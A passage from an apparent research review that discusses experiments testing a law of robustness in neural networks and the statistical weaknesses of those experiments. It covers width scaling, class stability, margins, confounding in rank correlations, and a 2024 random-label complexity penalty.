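To test their law of robustness, von Berg and colleagues trained networks of increasing width and measured two quantities. The first, class stability, is the average input distance, which they estimated by attacking each image at increasing radii until the prediction changed. The second is the average margin divided by an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. They used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks they compared had at least 99% training accuracy.

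In the eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, both quantities rose with width and then levelled off, as test accuracy did. Weight norms changed differently with width and did not track accuracy. Class stability also rose with width in the convolutional networks and in networks with a step activation function, which jumps from 0 to 1. The distances for the step-activation networks are less certain because the function's slope is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient attacks have no usable gradient.

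Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50%, which is normal for fully connected networks and close to what Zhang and colleagues had found ten years earlier, but far below what convolutional networks achieve. The average distance over all images includes misclassified ones, so about half of the measured stability may have come from wrong predictions. Higher stability therefore does not necessarily mean higher robust accuracy.

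The experiments did not reach n times d parameters, the number that the law concerns. For CIFAR-10 that number is 154 million, while the widest eight-layer network has about 36 million parameters. Stability levelled off well before 154 million, and von Berg and colleagues suggest that it stops rising as networks approach the best classifier their design allows.

The eight-layer comparison on CIFAR-10 is also statistically weak. It has only four widths, because the narrowest network never reached 99% training accuracy. Any two quantities that both rise with width will have a perfect rank correlation over four points, even if neither affects the other. Jiang and colleagues warned against this design in 2019 because when an experiment changes only one setting, that setting may cause both trends.

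Varying many settings, as they did, makes such coincidences less likely but cannot rule them out. Dropout, for instance, might reduce the generalisation gap and change the margins through separate mechanisms. Testing whether the margin itself matters would require changing it alone, but every known way of changing it also changes the weights and what the network has learned.

*Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) intervened on complexity directly by training networks to predict real and random labels at the same time and penalising success on the random ones. The penalty did not improve generalisation, although classical theory predicts that it should. Jiang and colleagues had already explained why such a failure is hard to interpret. The penalty may make training harder in other ways, or ordinary gradient descent may already limit the same quantity,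 leaving the penalty little to add.
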